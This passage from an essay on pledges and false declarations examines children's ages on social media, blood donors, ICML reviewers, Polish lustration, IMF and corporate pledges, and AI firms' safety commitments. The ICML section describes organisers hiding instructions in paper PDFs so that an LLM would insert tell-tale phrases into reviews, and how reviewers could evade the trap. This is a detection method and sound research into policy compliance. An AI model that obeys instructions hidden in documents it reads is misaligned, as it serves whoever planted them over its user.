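Social media platforms require a date of birth to open an account, and most large ones refuse anyone who claims to be under 13. Younger children who want an account therefore have a strong motive to lie, and until recently platforms rarely checked.

Ofcom's *Children's User Age Wave 3* (2024), a survey for the UK's communications regulator, compared children's real ages with the ages on their profiles. In August 2024, 22 per cent of 8- to 17-year-olds with their own profile had at least one on which they appeared to be 18 or over. The figure was 17 per cent for ages 8 to 12, 26 per cent for ages 13 to 15 and 28 per cent for ages 16 and 17.

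Many of these children had never claimed to be adults. For example, a girl who says she is 13 when she is eight will be listed as 18 when she is really 13. A fifth of the sample did not know what age they had entered, so the researchers estimated it from how long they had had the profile. The evidence is also weaker than for gun buyers, because the survey relied on what children admitted rather than on platform records. Ofcom warned that some children might not want to admit to using these sites under age, and treats its figures as a minimum.

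The 22 per cent figure also leaves out most of the lies, because a ten-year-old who claims to be 13 has given a false age but doesn't appear to be an adult. The platforms did not accept users under 13, so nearly every younger child's profile must have had a false date of birth. Earlier research for Ofcom found that 60 per cent of 8- to 12-year-olds who used the platforms had their own profile, even though a truthful answer would have kept them out. Up to two-thirds of these children had help from a parent or guardian, so they are unlikely to have felt much guilt.

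Users who gave a false age also risked little. BBC News' *'It's so easy to lie'* describes how its journalists set up accounts on several major platforms by giving an age over 18, without being asked for proof. Only about a fifth of children in the 2024 survey said a platform had ever asked them to prove their date of birth.

The UK has since stopped accepting a declared age as a way to protect children from the most harmful material. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services that allow pornography, or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from it. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) confirms that a user's own declaration of age cannot meet that standard. Companies can instead estimate age from a photograph of the user's face or match the face to an identity document, among other methods. Between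 July and December 2025, 32 services that Ofcom examined completed more than 69 million checks, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

The checks seem to have put some children off visiting pornography sites, but almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks. On dating apps, the checks made no visible difference at first. In December 2025, 12 per cent of 15- to 17-year-olds who used the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as before the new duties began. These figures come from fewer than 200 teenagers in each month. Some social media companies still ask users to declare their age, then use software to estimate from their behaviour whether the declared age is true. Ofcom has serious doubts about how well this works, and thinks some companies may have missed a large proportion of the children on their platforms.

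Only 5 per cent of children told Ofcom that they had got round an age check, though 16 per cent thought they could, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*. These figures rely on the word of the same children whose stated ages needed checking. It will be hard to learn whether false declarations have become less common, because Ofcom has cancelled the next round of its survey. The official notice, *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, explains that the survey's method is no longer feasible now that the new rules are in force.

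A child who lies about her age still faces no penalty. British law instead penalizes companies that fail to check, and Ofcom has fined one pornography provider £1.35 million. Under the Taft-Hartley affidavits, the threat of prison fell on the union officer who lied, not on the union that benefited. The British arrangement is better suited to screening because it penalizes the party that can check.

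### Blood donors

Before giving blood, donors answer questions about drug use, sex, travel and illness, and sign to confirm their answers. The blood service then tests the blood. Most donors have no reason to lie, because they usually receive only a biscuit, and people who suspect they have a dangerous infection rarely want to pass it on.

There was no blood test for HIV until 1985, but from 1983 American blood banks asked people at high risk not to donate. *Risk of Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Transmission by Blood Transfusions Before the Implementation of HIV-1 Antibody Screening* (Busch and colleagues, 1991) estimated that in San Francisco the risk of infection from a single unit of blood reached about 1 per cent in late 1982, then fell steeply before the test was available. The request may not explain the whole fall, because other things changed in those years, including how much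 people knew about the disease. But the fall is hard to explain unless many people at risk stayed away, even though nobody could have caught them if they had donated.

For *Estimates of Infectious Disease Risk Factors in US Blood Donors*, Williams and colleagues (1997) sent an anonymous questionnaire to recent donors, and about 35,000 replied. Of these, 1.9 per cent reported something that should have disqualified them when they donated, although all had passed the blood centre's questions.

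That is close to the 1.7 per cent of gun applications that American agencies denied in 2021, but the two figures can't show whether donors and gun buyers are equally honest, because both depend on how many ineligible people there were to begin with. The share of ineligible people who went ahead is a more useful measure. In *Views and Experiences of Men Who Have Sex with Men on the Ban on Blood Donation*, Grenfell and colleagues (2011) surveyed British men who were subject to what was then a lifetime ban. Of those who had had penetrative sex with a man, 10.6 per cent had given blood when the rules excluded them. Well over half of the under-13s on social media platforms had evaded the age limit, so the ban on donors worked far better, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

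Some of the men thought that the rule was unfair or that their own risk was low. Others trusted the tests to catch any infection, or worried about who would see their answers. These reasons had little to do with personal gain. The men had all signed falsely, but one in a long monogamous relationship may have been right that his blood was safe. The rule also turned away many men who answered honestly and posed no danger. In 2021 the UK began asking all donors the same questions about their recent sexual behaviour, and those questions are closer to what the blood service needs to know.

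A blood service can't count false answers directly from infection tests. An infected donor may have answered truthfully because he didn't know he had been exposed, and a donor who lied may be healthy. The tests can also miss a very recent infection. The service depends most on donors' answers during this period, but donors have little reason to lie.

### Reviewers who agreed not to use language models

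In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large annual meeting of AI researchers, tested a promise instead of a statement of fact. Researchers review one another's papers for the conference, and many now use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to help them. The organisers' Policy A banned any use of LLMs in reviewing, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews.

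Reviewers said which policy they preferred, and nobody who strongly preferred Policy B was assigned to Policy A, so those who agreed to work without an LLM under Policy A had an easy alternative. But some had another reason to agree. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on a Policy A review of their own paper only if they were willing to review under Policy A themselves. ICML's *LLM Policy* also warned reviewers that their own papers could be rejected if they broke the rules.

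The organisers then hid instructions in every paper's PDF that an LLM would read but a person would not see. An LLM that followed them would put two particular phrases into the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person also checked every suspicious review.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers under Policy A used an LLM in 795 reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each one had broken the policy. It estimated the chance that it had wrongly flagged even one review at one in 10,000.

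The true number of violations was almost certainly higher. Reviewers could have removed the hidden instructions or rewritten the LLM's text, and the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues think the trick may have caught only the most careless cases, in which someone gave the PDF to an LLM and copied its output.

The organisers' account does not include the number of reviewers under Policy A, so the share who broke their promise cannot be calculated. The 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, which often allowed LLM use. If half of all reviews came under Policy A, for example, the detected violation rate under that policy would be about 2 per cent.

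Some of these reviewers may have agreed to Policy A in good faith and then turned to an LLM just before the deadline. Only 51 of the 506 had LLM use flagged in more than half of their reviews, which suggests that many broke the rule only occasionally, although they could also have hidden it better in their other reviews. The organisers did not judge the reviewers' intentions, but several hundred experts still broke a promise that they could easily have declined to make, even though their own papers were at stake.

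### Polish officials and the secret police

Ineligible people have a reason to lie on every declaration described so far, because they will not get the gun or the account if they tell the truth. Poland tried to weaken that incentive for officials who had worked for the communist secret police.

Poland's 1997 lustration (vetting) law required senior officials, judges, members of parliament and candidates for these posts to declare whether they had worked for or secretly collaborated with the communist security services. The law did not remove officials who admitted this, but the state published their admissions so voters could take them into account. Officials who falsely denied it lost their posts and could not hold public office for ten years.

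This reduces the benefit of signing falsely. If the law had barred all former collaborators, a guilty official would have had nothing to lose by lying, because he would have lost his post whether he confessed or was caught. Under the Polish law, he could keep it by telling the truth. A politician whose voters would never forgive him still had good reason to lie, but a judge or civil servant with a minor episode in his past could admit to it and go on working. The state also learned from admissions about blackmail risks that it could only have suspected from a refusal to sign.

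Poland's secret police destroyed many of their files in 1989 and 1990, so an official whose file was gone could lie with little risk. Officers may also have exaggerated their success at recruiting informers, so a surviving file could incriminate someone who had never agreed to help. Tadeusz Matyjek, a member of parliament, declared that he had not collaborated, and the courts found that he had lied. In *Matyjek v. Poland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that the proceedings had been unfair, partly because much of the evidence was secret and he could not take his notes out of the room where he read it. It did not decide whether his declaration was true. The number of officials whom Polish courts found to have lied is therefore an unreliable measure of how many lied.

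Some people refused to make declarations even under this milder system. Poland widened the law in 2006 to cover many more people, including journalists and academics, and required new declarations. Bronisław Geremek, a former adviser to the Solidarity trade union and former foreign minister, was then a member of the European Parliament. He had already declared under the earlier law that he had not collaborated, but in 2007 he refused to do so again and risked losing his seat. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down much of the new law that May.

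### Immigration forms and punishment for the lie

American visa and citizenship forms ask applicants whether they have committed crimes, persecuted anyone or belonged to a terrorist group. People often mock these questions as a way to screen out terrorists, and the criticism is mostly fair, because a guilty applicant has a great deal to gain by lying and officials often can't look up what he did in another country. But as with the union affidavits, if the truth comes out later, the government can act on the lie without having to prove the original crime in a criminal trial.

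Feodor Fedorenko had been a guard at the Nazi extermination camp at Treblinka, in occupied Poland. When he applied for an American visa in 1949, he said he had spent the war as a farmer and a factory worker. He got the visa and became a citizen in 1970. The government discovered his past and sued in 1977 to revoke his citizenship. Fedorenko admitted that he had been a guard, but said that the Germans had forced him and that he had not hurt any prisoners.

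The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Fedorenko v. United States* (1981). The law he had entered under excluded anyone who had helped persecute civilians, even unwillingly, so a truthful answer would have kept him out. The government did not have to prove that he had killed or beaten anyone. It deported him in 1984 to the Soviet Union, where a court sentenced him to death.

His false declaration got him in, and almost 30 years passed before the government used it against him. Punishing false declarations can also threaten harmless people. People lie on forms about all sorts of things, and a government that could revoke citizenship for any lie would have power over many of them. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017), the case of a Bosnian refugee who had lied about her husband's military service. It held that the government could not convict someone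 of obtaining citizenship illegally, and so revoke it, unless the lie had played some part in their getting it. Lawmakers have since used the same approach with AI developers, by penalising certain false statements about safety.

### Who lied and who stayed away

The table shows what is known about each declaration. The last column mixes different kinds of measurement, so its figures should not be ranked against each other.

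| Declaration | Motive to lie | Chance of detection | Penalty for lying | Measured false signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gun purchase form | Strong for barred buyers | High if the record is complete | Up to ten years in prison, but very few prosecutions | 1.7% of applications denied in 2021, including some errors |
| Age on social media, UK | Strong for children | Low before the checks of 2025 | None for the child | 22% of 8- to 17-year-olds with a profile appeared to be adults in 2024 |
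| Blood donor questionnaire | Weak | Low, since tests find infections rather than conduct | Usually none beyond exclusion from donating | 1.9% of US donors in the 1990s; 10.6% of British men under the lifetime ban |
| ICML promise not to use LLMs | Moderate, mainly to save time | Low for anyone who took care | Rejection of the reviewer's own papers | 506 reviewers caught; rate unknown |
| Polish lustration declaration | Weaker than under a ban, but public shame remained | Depended on whether a file had survived | Loss of office and a ten-year ban | No reliable rate |
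| US immigration forms | Very strong for excluded applicants | Low at first, sometimes higher years later | Refusal, deportation or loss of citizenship | No reliable rate |

None of these figures includes people who saw the question and decided not to apply, so for gun buyers it is impossible to tell whether the form works as a deterrent. Even if all 371,000 denials in 2021 were correct and the checks caught every barred applicant, the count would be the same whether barred people had wanted to make 400,000 applications that year or 3.7 million. In the first case, the form and the check behind it deterred about 7 per cent of those applications; in the second, about 90 per cent.

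The deterrent effect is easier to see when someone measures the harm itself, as Busch and colleagues did with infected blood. Even then, it is difficult to separate the effect of the signature from that of the check. Someone barred from buying a gun may stay away because he fears a perjury charge, or just because he knows the check will block the sale. Some people who stay away are also eligible. A man with an old conviction that a court has since expunged may be entitled to buy a gun, but if he isn't sure how to answer the question, he may decide that a hunting rifle isn't worth the risk of ten years in prison.

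## Comparisons of signatories with non-signatories

A criminal record can show that a gun buyer's statement was false, but researchers can't observe how a government or company that signed a promise would have behaved without signing it. They have to compare signatories with non-signatories, and the members of each group chose whether to sign. Any difference in their conduct may therefore be a selection effect, a binding effect or both.

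Comparing signatories with non-signatories only after the pledge can make an ineffective pledge look successful. Suppose 40 of 100 factories sign a safety pledge, and in the following year they average four accidents each while the others average eight. If the signatories averaged five accidents in the year before they signed and the others averaged nine, both groups improved by one, and the pledge probably made no difference. Comparing the change in each group removes the effect of any fixed difference between them. This method fails if the signatories were already improving faster, perhaps because new managers had both signed the pledge and replaced the old machinery.

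Researchers can instead match each signatory with a non-signatory that had a similar size, trade and accident record before the pledge. The pairs may still differ in ways that nobody measured, such as how much the managers care about safety. Some researchers therefore build a statistical model of the decision to sign. If factories that were more willing to sign than the model predicted are also safer than expected, the researchers attribute part of that safety to an unmeasured cause of both. These models depend on assumptions about unmeasured causes, and nobody can check those assumptions directly.

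Selection is a problem for people who want to know whether pledges work, but it can help an insurer decide which factories to cover. In the example, the signatories are safer, even though signing did not make them safer. But the insurer could have learned that from last year's accident figures. A signature is useful for screening only if it helps people predict conduct better than they could from what they already know.

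### A promise about foreign currency

Political scientists have debated these two effects most thoroughly for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict current-account payments, which mainly means letting importers and others buy foreign currency to pay suppliers abroad. A government short of foreign currency will be tempted to break the promise. It cannot formally withdraw its acceptance, and the IMF neither directly rewards countries for accepting nor punishes them for staying out.

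Simmons (2000), in *Commitment and Compliance in International Monetary Affairs*, examined 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. In the raw data, governments restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years after they had accepted Article VIII and in 76 per cent of other years. Some of that gap arises because richer countries were more likely to accept, so Simmons adjusted for growth, trade shocks, reserves, use of IMF loans and the time since the last restriction. She estimated that acceptance lowered the chance of a restriction from 87 to 69 per cent for otherwise identical countries. The effect was largest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had lifted its restrictions. It had almost vanished after six years, by which time few countries of either kind reimposed restrictions.

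Simmons argued that governments kept the promise because they would lose their reputation with traders and investors if they broke it. She acknowledged in a footnote that a government's acceptance was probably related to its other plans, and that she had not corrected for this.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used the same data to examine what governments did before they signed. Starting about four years before signing, the share that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent. Once she allowed for economic conditions, future signatories in those four years behaved no differently from existing ones. Governments restricted payments least in the year they signed and somewhat more afterwards. IMF officials urged members to lift their restrictions before accepting Article VIII, which helps to explain the pattern.

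She then modelled the decision to sign together with the later behaviour of signatories and non-signatories. Governments that signed more readily than their circumstances predicted also restricted payments less than predicted (a correlation of −0.53). A belief in open markets, which no economic statistic measures directly, might explain both. After allowing for such unmeasured causes, von Stein estimated that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had lifted its restrictions, and had virtually no effect after that. She estimated that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the treaty's apparent effect in a standard model.

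Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty that binds governments should also screen them, because those that expect to break their promise will stay away if breaking it is embarrassing. They added that a government might lift its restrictions early to prepare for signing, in which case some of what von Stein called selection is an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this objection. Future signatories were more open than countries that never signed, even long before signing, and a government anxious about its reputation would be unlikely to relax once it had signed.

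Simmons and Hopkins also showed that her figures depended heavily on technical choices. When they reran her model assuming no hidden causes, the estimated effect was 13.7 points instead of 9.8 in the first year, and 16.4 instead of 12.9 in the second. Allowing for selection had therefore reduced the estimated effect by between 21 and 28 per cent. Most of the gap between the two sides' estimates came from other decisions, especially how to allow for the time since a country's last restriction. Her model also included a variable that identified many signatories perfectly, which makes this kind of model's estimates unreliable.

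Simmons and Hopkins preferred to match signatories with similar non-signatories. They took 66 countries that had signed and looked for matches among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not. Most of these were poor matches, with an average estimated chance of signing of 2 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the signatories. They found close matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. The matched countries had restricted payments in the same number of the previous four years and had similar growth, trade and openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, though the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points.

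That is a large effect, but it may not all be due to the promise. In one of the matched samples, about two-thirds of the signatories still had restrictions in the year before they signed. The IMF generally didn't let a country sign while it kept its restrictions, so many of these governments presumably lifted them in order to sign. The difference a year later may be due as much to this requirement as to the commitment. Simmons and Hopkins also conceded that matching can't remove hidden differences, and in a later review Simmons described the methods for dealing with selection as "highly imperfect".

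Signatories behaved better than their economic statistics would have suggested. Von Stein attributes this to a hidden commitment to open markets, while Simmons and Hopkins argue that the promise also restrained them. Under either explanation, a foreign supplier deciding whether to sell to an importer on credit could learn something from the signature.

He could still be badly wrong about a particular country. The Dominican Republic had accepted Article VIII throughout the 31 years that Simmons examined, but it restricted payments in every one of them. Simmons counted all restrictions, including any that the IMF had temporarily approved. A country's failure to sign was weaker evidence than its signature, because the IMF could keep out a government that wasn't ready but couldn't make a government sign, even one willing to comply. Von Stein therefore thought that the suitable countries that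 stayed out outnumbered the unsuitable ones that got in.

### Human rights treaties

A government can usually join a human rights treaty without first improving its conduct. According to the Washington Monthly, some researchers have found that states that join these treaties are more likely to abuse human rights than states that don't. The treaties themselves are unlikely to cause the abuse, and Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, offers selection as the likely explanation. He estimated states' preferences with a method also used to place members of Congress on a political scale, then matched states that were similarly likely to join.

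In PoliSciData's summary, the convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, while the convention against torture and the covenant on civil and political rights had no notable effect. A country's signature on either of the last two was a poor guide for a refugee choosing a safe country. Abusive governments risked little by signing, and they had more criticism to deflect.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

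Poor performers in the American chemical industry also signed up. Its main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

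The association required all its members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each chose its own target, and one could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and during the 1990s the association expelled no member for falling short.

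King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, could test the programme because federal law requires factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners have signed. They followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

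Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. So were larger firms, those with better-known names and those in dirtier branches of the industry. Membership was therefore slight evidence that a firm was dirtier than a similar non-member. In the signing model, this means a larger share of untrustworthy firms signed than of trustworthy ones (U was greater than T). King and Lenox suggest that dirty firms had more to gain from membership, because they could cite it after an accident or in a lawsuit and had more to learn from other companies.

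Some of this pattern may be unrelated to the pledge. Many firms had joined the association for its lobbying long before Responsible Care existed, and entered the programme when it began. But firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 knew what they were adopting, and they were also dirtier than their peers. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

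The programme didn't seem to improve its members either. After 1990, non-members' annual reductions in emissions became about 11 percentage points faster, while members' became only about 2 points faster. Members also lost ground to other firms in the same lines of business. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, so their evidence that the programme failed to help was stronger than their evidence that it did harm. Total emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and anyone who looked only at the members would probably have thought the pledge had worked.

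These comparisons assume that a pledge doesn't affect non-signatories. King and Lenox mention that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to companies that hadn't joined and made them clean up faster. If so, the programme did more good than the gap between the groups suggests, though customers still couldn't use membership to find a clean supplier. The programme may still have reassured people. In later research on the industry's self-regulation, Barnett and King found that it reduced the spillover from members to other chemical companies.

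### UN-backed pledges for companies and investors

The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive, and must then publish a yearly report on its progress. The UN has removed thousands of companies for not reporting, which is more than the chemical association did. But a company that behaves badly can avoid removal by publishing its report.

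Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared members of a UN programme with non-members among almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse on the human rights and environmental measures that are costly to improve, and improved only in more superficial ways. Berliner and Prakash concluded that members were gaining goodwill from the programme without making expensive changes. Their outcome measures came from ratings of corporate conduct, and raters may find more to criticise in a famous multinational than in an obscure firm. King and Lenox's evidence is stronger in this respect because factories report their emissions on the same form, however well known they are.

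Investors have a similar pledge, the UN-supported Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), whose signatories promise to take environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues into account. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared the ESG ratings of companies held by signatories and by other institutional investors. Outside the United States, signatories held better-rated companies. American signatories' holdings were rated at best similarly to those of non-signatories, and worse if the signatory had recently performed badly, served mainly retail customers or joined late.

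Those three groups had a commercial reason to sign. Kim and Yoon (2023), in *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG*, found that American mutual funds attracted more money after their managers signed, regardless of the funds' prior ESG scores, and that the scores generally didn't improve. Customers were apparently rewarding the signature itself. As the list of signatories becomes better known, B (the benefit of signing) rises for everyone, and it rises most for a fund manager who is losing customers.

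American and foreign signatories made the same promises but acted on them differently, so the text of a pledge is not enough to judge it by. Gibson Brandon and her co-authors attribute the American results partly to commercial motives and partly to uncertainty about whether US law allowed managers to put ESG aims ahead of returns. An American manager who did little after signing may have signed cynically, or may have been following cautious legal advice.

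### Teenagers and abstinence

Pledges to abstain from sex before marriage spread among American teenagers in the 1990s, with encouragement from religious groups. Bearman and Brückner (2001) found in *Promising the Future* that pledgers first had sex substantially later than other teenagers. The delay appeared only in schools where some students, but not too many, had pledged, perhaps because a pledge doesn't distinguish anyone if everyone takes it.

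Rosenbaum (2009), in *Patient Teenagers?*, used the same national survey but matched the two groups much more closely. She began with people over 15 who in 1995 had neither had sex nor taken a pledge. By 1996, 289 of them had pledged. She compared them with 645 who hadn't but had given similar answers in 1995 about religion, sex, birth control and many other subjects. Five years later, the groups did not differ in premarital sex, sexually transmitted infections or the age at which they first had sex. Pledgers reported an average of 0.1 fewer partners in the past year, and were less likely to have used condoms or other birth control.

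Rosenbaum's sample had 289 pledgers, so she could have missed a modest effect, and most of her measures were self-reported. But her result suggests that someone who already knew a teenager's views on religion and sex would learn little more about the teenager's future conduct from a pledge. A stranger might learn something, because religious teenagers were more likely to sign.

After five years, 82 per cent of the pledgers denied ever having pledged. Rosenbaum could still identify them because the survey had asked them about it in 1996. If she had relied on their later answers, she would have counted most of the pledgers as non-pledgers. People who had broken the promise might well have been the most likely to forget it, and in that case the pledge would have looked far more effective than it was.

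### Entry, inspection and expulsion

The table compares the programmes during the years that researchers examined.

| Programme | What a signatory had to do first | Checks and expulsion | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF Article VIII | Generally, lift its restrictions | The IMF could see restrictions; acceptance was permanent | More open governments |
| Responsible Care | Join the trade association | Self-assessment; no expulsions for poor conduct | Dirtier firms than their peers |
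| Global Compact | Send a letter from the chief executive | Removal for failing to report | US members that did worse on costly measures |
| Principles for Responsible Investment | Commit to six principles | Mainly the signatory's own reports | Better investors abroad, no better in the US |
| Abstinence pledges | Nothing | None | More religious teenagers |

Article VIII attracted better actors than Responsible Care, and the most likely reason is its entry requirement. Governments had to do much of what they were promising before they could sign, whereas chemical companies could join first and improve later, or join without ever improving. The permanence of acceptance seems less important. It gave governments a reason to think carefully before they signed, but it also meant that the IMF couldn't remove countries like the Dominican Republic from the list.

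Five programmes are too few to show what each feature contributes. Investors outside the United States behaved fairly well under the PRI even though it had no demanding entry test. Abstinence pledges also attracted the people they were meant for without any checks, probably because a teenager who didn't share the belief had little to gain by signing. Weak entry rules do the most damage when poor performers have a reputation to repair. This is common among companies because trade associations tend to write codes for industries the public distrusts, as Nash observes in her survey of environmental codes.

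An organisation could apply the IMF's approach to companies by inspecting them before letting them sign, but the inspector would need evidence to examine. The IMF could find out whether a country was restricting payments. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions reports, but warned that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Companies can also withdraw from most pledges, which governments could not do under Article VIII.

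It is harder for a group of competitors to expel a member than it is for the IMF or the UN. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits the penalties that members of an industry can impose on each other. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that the American authorities would not accept "self-regulation" meant to exclude innovative rivals, but that they should not let exaggerated fears of this block well-intended schemes. A trade association can therefore enforce fair rules, but it needs evidence and a proper procedure, and a company it expels may sue.

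The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, inspected plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It twice gave its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox thought that the threat of being reported to the commission helped to make the institute effective, along with the small number of companies and the weak competition between them. Power companies could not easily have avoided the institute's standards by declining to sign, so its record is better evidence that inspection changes companies' conduct than that a company's willingness to sign shows its character.

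Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The results from the 1990s can't be applied to Responsible Care in its later form, since an audit might have persuaded the dirtiest firms to improve or leave.

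Pledges are harder to study in industries with only a few large companies. Simmons and Hopkins had 1,634 candidates for comparison and still couldn't find good matches for about 20 of their 66 signatories. If a dozen companies dominate an industry and 11 of them sign, the only one left to compare them with may have refused for reasons specific to that company.

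## What AI companies did after signing safety pledges

Most of the largest AI developers have signed at least one safety pledge, usually because a government asked them to. In July 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

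The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that someone could steal to run a model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They agreed to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

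The commitments had some large gaps. A few called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best, which then included OpenAI's GPT-4. Read literally, it let a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals ignore most of the promises. In September the administration changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

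### Thirty tests of the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues examined whether the 16 companies had kept these promises. They listed 30 specific actions based on the wording of the commitments, such as setting up a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned one point for each action it had taken, according to its own documents published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, which the whole team then discussed and settled.

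The scorers disagreed about a quarter of the scores, which suggests that the commitments were vague. One of the 30 actions was to "protect children". Meta earned this point by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined the same goal. If careful readers can't agree on what counts as keeping a promise, they will struggle to identify false signers.

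The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with four points (13.3 per cent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies had signed essentially the same text, so a customer who looked only at the signatures would have rated OpenAI and Apple the same.

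Some points were easy to earn. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, largely because companies that didn't make any such content received full marks by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Every company described what its models could do, which it would want to do anyway to sell them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

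The paper gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. They differ because the detailed table gives Palantir all three available points for security, while the text lists it among the companies that earned none. With Palantir's points, the companies earned 11 out of a possible 48, or 22.9 per cent, and without them they earned eight, or 17 per cent. The overall average of 53.3 per cent includes Palantir's three points, so 22.9 per cent fits the rest of the paper. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting their weights.

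The scores measure disclosure, which is a rough guide to conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven promises in private and score badly. For example, a company with no points for security may still have excellent security. Secrecy is sometimes sensible, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. A company that is good at publicity might also score well without being especially careful.

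The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. That would be a selection effect, but it may have little to do with eagerness to sign. Six of the first seven were founders or later members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and they averaged 74.4 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, below the September group's average. A company's status as a leading developer was therefore a better predictor of its score than its signing date.

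The study has no scores for companies that didn't sign, or for the signatories before July 2023, so it can't show whether the pledge attracted more careful companies or changed the ones that signed. Researchers could apply the same 30 tests to developers that didn't sign, such as Mistral and xAI, and to documents that the signatories published before the pledge. Even then, they would be comparing a small number of companies that differ in size, products and lawyers. As a simpler remedy, Wang and colleagues recommend that each signatory of a future pledge report publicly after about six months on what it has done, and on which of those steps it would not have taken without the pledge.

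### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The promises companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks and what it would do if a model came too close to a level of risk the company considered intolerable.

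Sixteen organisations signed at first, and the British government added more names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) a few days before the Paris summit. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists 20 signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eleven had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI (in draft). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other seven (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had not published one.

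Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a full framework when METR compiled its list, as had one of the four that joined later. Some of the later signatories may have had little time to prepare. The list is undated and the count may have risen since, but any of the other nine organisations that has published since then did so after the deadline.

All 20 organisations had signed, so their signatures didn't show which of them would produce the document. Anyone could check this a year later, which is too late for a government that has already relied on a signature but still useful for deciding how much to trust the same company's next promise.

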